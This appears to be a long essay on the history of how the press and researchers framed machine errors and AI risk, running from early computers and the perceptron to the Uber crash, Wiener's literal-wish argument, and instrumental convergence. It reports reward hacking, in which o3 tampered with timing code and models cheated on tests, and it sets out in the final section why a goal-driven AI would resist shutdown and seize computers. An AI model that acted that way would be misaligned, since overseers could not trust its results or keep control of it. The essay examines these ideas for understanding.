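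American companies began installing computers in their offices in the early 1950s. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the work of Charles Yood, a history student who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases in IBM's archives. Media accounts had promised mechanical brains that could work "faster than a human, tirelessly, and without errors", and office workers concluded that their jobs were at risk. The computer industry countered the image of the electronic brain as a job destroyer with a large publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress. A 1961 government study of 20 companies seemed to support the industry. Of 2,800 employees whose work a new computer affected, only nine were laid off. Yood finds the number a little misleading, because some companies transferred staff instead, or waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

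The campaign dealt with jobs rather than mistakes. Film comedies played on the computer's supposed perfection, either by showing it make mistakes or by exaggerating its accuracy. In *Desk Set* (1957), a computer mistakenly dismisses an entire research department, the head of the television network and the engineer who installed it, who is not on the payroll. In *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), which *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* discusses, people use a naval missile computer to predict roulette results with improbable accuracy.

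### The perceptron

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images by having its mistakes corrected. It was a simplified model of a network of nerve cells. A trainer showed it a picture and told it whether its answer was right or wrong, and this feedback changed how much weight it gave to each part of the input. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes footage from the mid-1960s in which the machine mistakes George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his long hair. The researcher then flips a switch labelled "wrong" and continues the training.

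The New York Times introduced the perceptron in July 1958 with the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Another newspaper used "Shades of Frankenstein!", according to Open Book Collective. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) complained that the popular press had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds". He cited a headline from Tulsa, Oklahoma, about a "Frankenstein Monster" supposedly designed by the US Navy, which paid for the research.

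Some of this came from Rosenblatt himself. In his laboratory's own magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) had announced the coming birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that it would be possible to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. In his 1962 preface, Rosenblatt gave three reasons why other scientists had reacted badly. Two were the newspapers and the lack of mathematical rigour in his early reports. He thought the most important might be the third, a misunderstanding of his purpose, which was to study the brain and not to invent a device.

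The perceptron was an exception to Hartree's reassurance, because no programmer had thought out in advance how it would classify a man with long hair. The headlines about Frankenstein left out the much more useful point that a machine which learns from examples can make errors that nobody programmed into it.

### Five kinds of error

A computer error here means an unwanted result of operating a system that nobody responsible for the system intended. Deliberate harm is therefore not an error. In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by distinguishing two kinds of error. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault, while "errors of conclusion" can occur when every part works properly, for instance when a machine draws a false generalisation from its evidence. He thought that critics who made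 this claim had confused the two.

Later accidents need a finer division. The table below applies it to an imaginary robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | A part stops working properly | A sensor fails and the robot hits a shelf |
| Programming mistake | The instructions differ from what the programmer meant | The programmer enters feet where the program expects metres |
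| Bad objective | The program does what the designers meant, but they chose the wrong goal | The designers score only boxes per hour, and the robot speeds past people |
| Unforeseen conditions | The system works in the expected setting but meets a different one | Somebody climbs onto a shelf where the designers expected only boxes |
| Failed supervision | The people who should catch trouble do not | A guard stops watching, or the employer removes the guard |

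Berkeley's relay check helps only with component faults. Testing a program against its specification can reveal programming mistakes but not a bad objective. Reward hacking, where a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose, is an example of a bad objective. Software can discriminate because of its objective or because its training examples did not prepare it for everyone it would judge.

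One way to identify the kind of error is to find the repair that would have prevented the harm. This works well for a stuck relay, but in most serious accidents any of several repairs would have been enough, and choosing one to identify "the cause" is partly a decision about whom to blame.

### Deaths in factories

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, is usually considered the first person killed by a robot. In January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts, apparently because the retrieval system was working too slowly or giving wrong counts of its stock. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle hit him in the head. His family sued the manufacturer, arguing that the system lacked adequate safety devices, such as an alarm to warn people when the vehicle was approaching. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

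Williams was in the rack because something was wrong with the retrieval system, but that fault doesn't explain his death. The vehicle moved as its designers had intended, through a space they had assumed would be empty. His death was mainly a failure under conditions the designers had not foreseen, although a manufacturer could easily have foreseen that someone would go into the rack when the machine was slow.

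Kenji Urada died in a similar way at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, in July 1981. The 37-year-old maintenance worker went inside a robot's enclosure to check it. Opening the gate would have cut the power, but the company said he jumped over the fence and accidentally touched the switch that started the robot. Its arm pushed him into a grinding machine, and colleagues did not know how to stop it. When the story reached American newspapers that December, Utah's Deseret News put "Killer robot" in its headline and called him the first victim of the technological revolution, although Williams had died almost three years before him.

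No component had to fail for Urada to die, and the robot had no goal that involved him. The fence protected people only if they used the gate, and the colleagues who might have saved him lacked the training to do so. Both are matters of design and management, although Kawasaki's explanation makes the accident Urada's own fault.

The Volkswagen death at Baunatal in 2015 again involved a man inside a cage with a moving robot. The company blamed "human error", which rules out a component fault but very little else. The human could have been the contractor who died, a colleague who started the machine, the programmer who set its movements or the manager who planned the installation. Readers who saw only that phrase probably thought of one of the first two.

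### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it posted racist and other hateful messages. Many reports presented this as an education gone wrong. The Verge, a technology news site, said Twitter had taught the bot to be racist in less than a day.

That was only partly true. Tay did adapt to what users wrote, but it would also repeat a sentence on request, which is how users got some of its worst posts. The repeat function worked as its programmers intended, but they had not prepared for a crowd of people trying to make the bot say terrible things. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight". This makes Tay another failure in unforeseen conditions, although hostile users were not unusual on Twitter in 2016. The press still blamed the users more often than it blamed the company.

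### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The next day the city's police chief told the San Francisco Chronicle that the crash would have been difficult for a human or an automated driver to avoid, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. The chief thought Uber was probably not at fault. Others first blamed poor computer vision, and later the disabled emergency brake.

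The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019. According to the report, street lights illuminated the road, and the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was then roughly 110 metres from her.

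The system detected her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that it classified her as several different objects in turn and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Each time the classification changed, the software did not use its record of where she had been, which made her direction hard to calculate. Its designers had also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, a strange omission in a car for public streets. The nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away, and Streetsblog USA noted that pedestrians had crossed at this place before.

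The story of the disabled brake involved two braking systems. Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. Uber said its system and Volvo's were incompatible at the time. Uber had also designed its own system not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash, even though braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to act. The NTSB found that both decisions increased the risk.

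The car's sensors picked up an object in time, but Uber's software did not recognise the danger until very late. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, in which the car detected Herzberg in time and failed to stop only because the brake was switched off, is therefore too simple. The early commentators who blamed computer vision were partly right.

According to a preliminary NTSB report, the woman in the driver's seat first told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not used either of her phones until after the crash. The NTSB rejected this account in its final report. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards her phone for long periods, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

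It also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had made this more likely when, less than five months earlier, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

| Kind of error | Evidence in the Uber case |
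|---|---|
| Component fault | NTSB ruled out the car's mechanical condition |
| Programming mistake | None clearly established, though discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions could count |
| Bad objective | Arguably the rule against hard braking, if its purpose was a smoother ride |
| Unforeseen conditions | A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Failed supervision | A distracted operator, and a company that did not monitor its operators properly |

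Any of several changes might have saved Herzberg. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognised her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. A second operator, or the same operator without a phone, might have noticed her.

News reports before the board's final meeting explained much of this quite well. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, began with the failure to recognise a jaywalking pedestrian and the limits of the braking system. The Philadelphia Inquirer and Fortune both covered the cut in operators. But by then the crash was 20 months old, and the police chief's version had long been public.

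### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It then listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, followed by Herzberg's own actions and Arizona's insufficient regulation. The agency does not assign blame, and its investigation concentrated on Uber's safety culture, but a reader who sees only the probable cause will conclude that the operator was to blame.

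The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. This protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of a person who had little control.

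One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators did not realize that a valve was stuck open, partly because a control room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to take over within seconds. Early explanations of both accidents emphasized human error.

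Prosecutors treated the Uber crash similarly. A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

The operator may still be at fault under Elish's concept. She was not doing her one main task, and a court could reasonably hold her responsible for that. Elish's argument is about how much blame a person should bear, and it applies best where a company has given someone a job that people are known to do badly, such as watching a machine for hours in case it fails. Urada's case fits to some extent, since Kawasaki emphasised his jump over the fence. Tay's users fit poorly, because many of them were trying to cause the failure.

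The usual argument for automation encourages this way of assigning blame. The NTSB's Senate testimony about the Tempe crash began with the 36,560 people who died on American roads in 2018 and linked the large majority of these deaths to human error. If human error is the problem that automation is meant to solve, the person left in an automated car is the natural suspect when it crashes. A "killer robot" headline puts the blame on the machine instead. Both framings draw attention away from the company that chose the fence, the software or the number of operators.

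### A documentary about killer robots

Maxim Pozdorovkin's documentary *The Truth About Killer Robots*, which HBO broadcast in November 2018, starts from accidents like these. A lifelike android narrates the film. It opens with the death at Baunatal, then covers a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a truck. It also covers the Dallas police, who used a remote-controlled robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman in 2016.

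These cases have very little in common except that each involved a machine and a death. Baunatal was an industrial accident with a robot that could not recognise people. The Tesla driver had relied too heavily on a system that needed his attention. In Dallas there was no error, since police officers decided to kill a man and the robot worked as they intended. The word "killer" presents the robot as responsible in all three cases, and the android narrator strengthens that impression.

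The film's broader argument is that automation also harms people by taking away their work and weakening their contact with one another. It spends a good deal of time with factory workers, in scenes where the employers' decisions are easier to see. Its account of why machines fail is confusing, but the film gives more attention to the people around the machines than its title suggests.

### Accidents as researchers define them

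*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. Unlike the popular idea, this definition requires neither a broken part nor a machine with bad intentions. It places the cause in the design, so a system can be involved in such an accident while doing exactly what its program specifies.

Tay and the Uber system's failure with jaywalkers clearly qualify. Amodei and colleagues call the underlying problem distributional shift, where a system encounters conditions unlike those in its training. The early factory robots fit less well. They were poorly designed, but they learned nothing and pursued objectives only in a trivial sense. Better fences, alarms and worker training would have solved the problem without any AI research.

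The operator's role in the Tempe crash is harder to classify. Amodei and colleagues use oversight to mean the difficulty of judging a system's behaviour when people can check only a small part of it. Uber's operator could have seen everything that mattered by looking through the windscreen. Keeping a bored person alert is a problem for psychologists and managers, but it also becomes a design problem when a designer relies on that person to brake in an emergency.

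## The wish granted too literally

A machine with a bad objective can cause a disaster by doing exactly what its designers told it to do. This makes a poor headline, because nothing breaks and nobody disobeys. Folklore described the problem long before computers, in tales about people who get exactly what they wish for, and by 1949 Norbert Wiener was using these tales to explain automation. They are the only popular image of dangerous machines that described the alignment problem correctly, although the press often reported Wiener's warnings as a story about something else.

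### Wiener's argument

Wiener gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and Science printed it the following May. He started from a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) explained to the readers of Fortune that the program had two ways to learn. One routine stored past positions and their outcomes, and the other improved how the program evaluated a position.

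A simple game-playing machine appraises a position by adding up numbers. It gives a fixed weight to each thing a good player cares about, such as captured pieces or freedom to move, and makes the legal move with the highest total. A learning machine also goes back over finished games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it.

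From there the argument has roughly four steps:

1. A machine that learns will use methods that its designer did not choose and may not understand.
2. People can probably work out what it is doing sooner or later, but it works much faster than they do, so they may find out only after it has finished.
3. Being able to switch it off helps only if they know in time that they should.
4. Where people cannot count on stepping in, the result depends on the purpose they gave the machine at the start. They had better be sure that it is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

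Wiener explained the third step using the disease locomotor ataxia. A patient may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his body. A person who can switch a machine off but has no idea when to do it has the same problem.

The fourth step requires a perfect objective only when people cannot see the results and change course in time, but those who quote it often drop that condition. A mistaken purpose does limited harm when people can intervene. In the longer version in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could grab when it headed for a tree. The Uber test car in Tempe had such controls, but its operator looked up too late, an example of ataxia in Wiener's sense.

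His most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs a rule for who has won. If the rule leaves out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that counts as a win under the rule but destroys the country.

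### The broom, the paw and the jinni

Wiener illustrated his point about purpose with three tales. In Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a lazy boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the spell to stop it. He is close to drowning when his master comes home. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, a couple use a magic paw to wish for £200. Machinery at the factory where their son works then kills him, and the company offers them £200 in sympathy. In the *Arabian Nights*, a fisherman opens a sealed jar and lets out a jinni who has sworn to kill whoever frees him.

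In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener drew the moral that magic is "singularly literal-minded". It grants exactly what the wisher asks for, even if a different wish would have been wiser or the words left out something important. Anyone who wants £200, but not if it means losing a son, has to say so. Wiener expected machines that learn to be just as literal. A machine playing a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

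The three tales do not fit this moral equally well. The broom fits best, since it has no ill will and fetches water exactly as the boy told it to. The jinni hardly fits, because the fisherman has asked for nothing and the jinni wants to murder him anyway. The paw is somewhere in between. A family can come by £200 in many ways, and a merely literal paw would have had no reason to choose the cruellest. Jacobs's holy man had enchanted it to teach people a lesson about defying fate. So two of Wiener's examples could lead a reader to think that the danger lay in a hostile will.

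*God and Golem, Inc.* also answers the objection that designers can make machines fail safely, for example by building a pump that empties itself when it breaks down instead of exploding. Wiener agreed that such "failsafe" devices were useful against a danger already recognised. They do very little about a danger nobody has thought of, such as the danger to the son in Jacobs's story, which his parents did not foresee.

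### What the newspapers printed

Wiener wrote his earliest known version of this warning for a general audience in 1949, when Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of The New York Times, invited him to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. According to the archive site Monoskop, which hosts the essay, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), Markel disliked the first draft and asked for another, but the article was not published at the time. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* adds that Markel had wanted to combine the two drafts and that Wiener thought this impractical. An independent scholar, Anders Fernstedt, found the essay among Wiener's papers in December 2012. It already included the genie and the monkey's paw, and it warned that machines "will do what we ask them to do", even when we should have asked for something else.

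The image did get into print the next year, when Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, told readers that anyone who finds a djinnee in a bottle had better leave it there. But newspapers at the time were more interested in his views on jobs. An August 1950 story in the Brooklyn Daily Eagle, reposted by the website Afflictor, opened with "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". The ruin was a decade or more of despair after robot factories had taken over people's work. Time's *Come the Revolution* described Wiener as a prophet whom hard-headed businessmen now listened to, and called his worry about automatic factories his "standard warning".

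*Time* returned to Wiener in January 1960, shortly after the Chicago lecture, with a report headed "Revolt of the Machines". The headline reversed his argument. A revolt means refusing orders, but in the lecture as *Science* printed it, the war machine and the broom are dangerous because they follow their orders to the end. People who fear a revolt will want tighter restraints or weaker machines, whereas Wiener wanted people to think harder about what they were asking for and to keep the ability to interfere.

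A headline writer with room for only one of the lecture's two ideas could focus on the slaves without inventing anything, though. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of dull Roman masters, and said that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He had also cited the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people, and warned that this catastrophe was getting nearer.

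Other writers also favored the evil or rebellious machine over the one that obeys too literally. Freethink reproduces a newspaper clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". Felicia Lamport's comic poem *A Sigh for Cybernetics* (1961), which Hong (2004) quotes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes mechanical giants "designed for compliance" that show "open defiance of science" and threaten to make mincemeat of Wieners. Burck's article in Fortune opens with the sorcerer's apprentice, but the same sentence adds Frankenstein's monster and murderous androids as examples of the same ancient fear. The apprentice's broom and Frankenstein's monster call for different precautions, because the broom obeyed too well and the monster did not obey.

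At least one mass-market magazine printed the accurate version, and it was as clear as anything in the Science article. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview from February 1964, the month before Wiener died, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers would get the upper hand and whether "thinking robots" might take over the earth. He kept returning to objectives. On war games, he said that the criterion for winning had better be "what you really want and not a formalization of what you want", since otherwise a computer could win the war technically and destroy everything. He also said that if people let machines become smarter than themselves, the result would be suicide rather than assassination.

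After Wiener's death, Time's *The Cybernated Generation* also quoted *God and Golem, Inc.* It places a sentence comparing attitudes to cybernetics with the old horror of sorcery directly before one about mechanical slaves who will not let us rest from thinking. In the book, those sentences are twenty pages apart, with the stories of the broom, the monkey's paw and the jinni between them.

### Samuel's refutation

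Wiener had used programs like Arthur Samuel's as evidence, and Samuel answered him in Science in September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he begins by rejecting the metaphor: "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He went on to say that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are those "of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote.

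Samuel was right that a checkers program has no will. Wiener had invited this correction with some of his language, such as his claim that learning machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, as if they were prisoners. Samuel's article works well as a reply to Butler or to "Revolt of the Machines".

Samuel's reply fails to answer the war game because he treated what a programmer intends and what is "specified in advance" as the same thing. Wiener's whole argument was that they can differ. The programmer of the war machine intends his country to survive, but he specifies a number of points. The machine's lack of a will makes matters worse, if anything, because a human officer with the same orders might stop and ask whether anybody had really meant this.

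There is a similar weakness in Samuel's claim that nothing comes out unless somebody has put it in. It is true in the sense that a theorem is contained in the axioms, but the theorem can still surprise a mathematician who knows the axioms. Samuel wrote every rule in his program, including the rule for learning, and the program went on to beat him.

Wiener and Samuel agreed on more than their exchange suggests. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of machines were merely those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. Samuel (1981) quoted this in draft comments on Wiener's work and thought it still valid. But he accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* also blames people, attacking "gadget worshipers" who hand a dangerous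 decision to a machine to avoid responsibility for it. It compares this to issuing some blank cartridges to a firing squad.

Samuel and Wiener did disagree about whether human understanding would keep up with the machines. According to Burck, Samuel held that people would have to learn more about thinking before they could build a better machine, and that their control would grow with their knowledge. Wiener thought this was no longer guaranteed once machines could learn, because a designer could then build a machine that performed well without understanding how it did so. Wiener's view has held up better, since engineers now routinely train neural networks without being able to explain how they arrive at most of their answers.

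The press simplified Samuel's argument much as it had simplified Wiener's. Freethink reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". Readers who followed the dispute through headlines would have thought it was about whether machines would rebel, with one expert on each side.

Checkers could not have settled the dispute. As Wiener noted in *God and Golem, Inc.*, the rules of a game define winning exactly, so setting the objective is no problem. Setting it is harder in activities where people have to judge success, such as translation. One way to test an English-to-Danish machine would be to have a second machine translate the Danish back into English and compare the result with the original. Wiener called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that copied their input unchanged would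 pass it without translating anything. He proposed having an expert translator correct the machine as a teacher corrects a pupil, an idea similar to today's training on human feedback.

### Bottles, gold and paperclips

Wiener also gave a peacetime example in the Science article, about a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles may have bankrupted him. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each bottle costs 6 cents to make and sells for 10 cents, and that customers will buy at most 100,000 a week. The machine is scored on how many bottles it makes, but the owner wants profit.

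| Bottles made per week (score) | Bottles sold | Income | Cost | Profit (aim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| 150,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | −$2,000 |

Up to 100,000 bottles a week, each extra bottle raises the score and adds 4 cents of profit. After that, each extra bottle still raises the score but loses 6 cents. If the old factory could make only 100,000 bottles a week, the owner would not have noticed the mistake, which starts to matter when he buys a better machine. Wiener made the same point when he wrote that human impotence had so far shielded people from the full effects of their folly.

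The numbers also show why he cared about speed. An owner who checks the books after one week at 200,000 bottles has lost $2,000, while one who waits 26 weeks has lost $52,000 and has 2.6 million bottles in the yard. Changing the score to bottles sold would fix this problem but create another, because a machine that also controlled prices could then sell every bottle for a cent.

Burck thought that business would take care of such problems. His Fortune article reported a warning from David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who had written in Science that a computer might route a highway by physical factors alone and overlook how ugly the result would be. They wanted people to work out more exactly what they wanted from machines before relying on them. Burck granted that they had a point but called their case one-sided. He argued that programming a computer forces people to state their problems more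 carefully than before, and that a company that let the machine do its thinking would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This is a reasonable answer for a company making bottles, where a mistake shows up in the accounts and ruins one firm. It is less reassuring for highways, which don't face that kind of competition, and it does not apply to nuclear war.

Later writers kept the structure of the story but changed the details. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and then could not eat. Russell credits Wiener with the warning. Midas is a good choice for a popular book because everyone knows the story and because, unlike the fisherman, he stated an objective. But he was also greedy, so readers may conclude that only greedy wishes go wrong,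 when a modest one like "make plenty of bottles" can go wrong too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, from a 2003 paper, is the paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the earth and then parts of space into facilities for making them. Wiener's bottle factory would eventually bankrupt its owner and stop, but nothing outside Bostrom's machine is strong enough to stop it. Bostrom's example is deliberately silly, to show that the machine needs neither hatred nor a grand ambition to be dangerous.

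### The boat race

For most of this history the examples were imaginary. In December 2016 OpenAI published a real one, small and harmless enough to be funny. Its researchers had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, and the researchers trained the agent to score points. They assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

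The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its circuit to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

This is reward hacking, and it answers Samuel fairly well, since the agent had no will and did only what its training had rewarded. Human players were in the upper rows of the bottle factory table, where points and racing go together, and the agent had moved further down, where they don't. OpenAI could switch the agent off and write about it. The experiment shows that an agent can raise a reasonable score without serving the score's purpose, but it doesn't show how often this happens in systems that matter.

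### Where the metaphor misleads

The boat-racing experiment differs from the fairy tales mainly in that the agent was given no words to take literally. In the tales, a wish is spoken once to something that understands language. The boat agent repeatedly received a number after its actions, and training made whatever had raised the number more likely. Designers therefore have to find something they can measure that will still track what they want after a machine has been trained extensively to increase it. People who learn about alignment from genie stories may instead think that the solution is to word the request more carefully.

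The tales are too pessimistic in one way. Midas gets one wish and the couple get three, but developers can look at what a system does, change the score and train it again. OpenAI could see that something was wrong just by watching the boat. Retraining works as long as the failure is visible and the developers survive it, so it still depends on Wiener's condition about being able to interfere in time.

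Wish stories are also too optimistic because the genie at least acts on the wish it was given. A trained system may end up pursuing something other than the score it was trained on, if the two happened to coincide during training. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that the paperclip story should have been about this problem. In his version, nobody asks for paperclips. Training produces a machine that pursues some small, useless object, so the designers get neither what they meant nor what they specified.

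Finally, the metaphor suggests that the machine misunderstands its instructions. This was a natural assumption in 1960, when computers could not follow an English sentence, but studies in 2025 found reward hacking in language models that understood their instructions well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work. On a larger set of software tasks the figure was under 1 percent, possibly because the model could not see the scoring code. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no all ten times. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark published that October, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5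 passed 76 percent of one set. In November 2025 Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated on the tasks.

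## The machine that turns on its makers

Popular media mostly portrayed machines that rebel, which make more interesting villains than machines that obey. In the usual story, a machine becomes self-aware, comes to resent or despise people, and attacks them. It usually has a humanlike body. In Entman's terms, the machine is both the cause of the problem and the party to blame, and the remedy is to destroy it or never build it.

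AI safety researchers also worry that a very capable machine could end up working against people, but their argument does not depend on the machine becoming conscious, hating people or having a body. From 2009 onwards, newspapers often reported this worry with the images and language of a machine revolt, sometimes with the researchers' help.

### Why the stories are about revolt

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

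| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against people |

Each hope for intelligent machines is tied to a fear of losing control of them. An owner who builds machines to rule over others has good reason to worry that the machines might stop taking orders. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", has much the same plot, in which artificial workers rebel and destroy their masters.

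*Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 review by the Royal Society and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gives three reasons why imaginary machines so often look human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own image. They also imagine machines doing human jobs. Finally, film and television need bodies on screen, and human actors can supply them most easily.

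Writers also portray machines as aggressive because storytelling favours conflict, and a world where nothing goes wrong is boring to read about. Studios approve films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why the *Terminator* series, begun in 1984, was due to reach its sixth film in 2019. News organisations short of time and advertising income use familiar stock images. According to the review, many in Britain illustrated articles about AI safety with the Terminator.

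Japanese fiction also tends to give its intelligent machines bodies, but it more often presents them as friends or tools. Its most common figure is Doraemon, a robot cat. Fictional machines can therefore have bodies without being hostile, although a body makes a hostile machine easier to film. The review drew on four workshops with more than 150 experts and did not count stories, so its comparison of Britain with Japan is an informed impression.

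Fiction also needs a fight that either side could win. *Not Built to Think About AI*, a 2011 essay warning readers not to generalise from stories, points out that nobody would find a story interesting if humans suddenly lost. Researchers who worry about superintelligence fear that kind of one-sided contest.

Some famous films are closer to the research than their reputation suggests. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL has no humanlike body and shows no particular hatred of the crew it kills. It tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. The University of Cambridge said in 2012 that I. J. Good, the statistician who had coined the term "intelligence explosion", advised the film's director, Stanley Kubrick.

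### Instrumental convergence

HAL's excuse is a small example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) gave the best-known early version of the argument. The transcript of his 2008 conference talk on it, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses a chess-playing robot as its example because nobody expects one to cause harm. He argued that, unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

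His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The machine has a goal and takes the actions that it predicts will best achieve it. It makes no difference what the goal is or whether the machine is a neural network or something else.
2. It knows enough about the world to predict how its own future actions will affect the result.
3. Some things help with almost any goal. A robot that is still running can play more chess than one that isn't. If it keeps its present goal, it will go on playing. Extra computing power and energy will help it play better.
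4. Nothing in the machine's goal or its circumstances makes these things too costly to pursue.
5. The machine will therefore tend to pursue them, even at other people's expense.

Omohundro called the results "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Much of the later dispute is about whether designers will counteract them.

The pull could be strong. Suppose a machine has 100 days to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and its own computer produces a million a day. If it only calculates, it will produce 100 million digits. If it spends the first ten days breaking into nine similar computers, it will produce ten million a day for the remaining 90 days, or 900 million. The same arithmetic would apply to a machine that counted grains of sand.

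The owner might notice the break-in and cancel the project, leaving no digits. Even so, the break-in produces more digits on average unless the chance of this is above 89 percent. Nobody included the owners of the nine computers in the machine's goal, so their interests don't affect its choice. But if the goal is only to reach 50 million digits by the deadline, one computer is easily enough and a second adds little.

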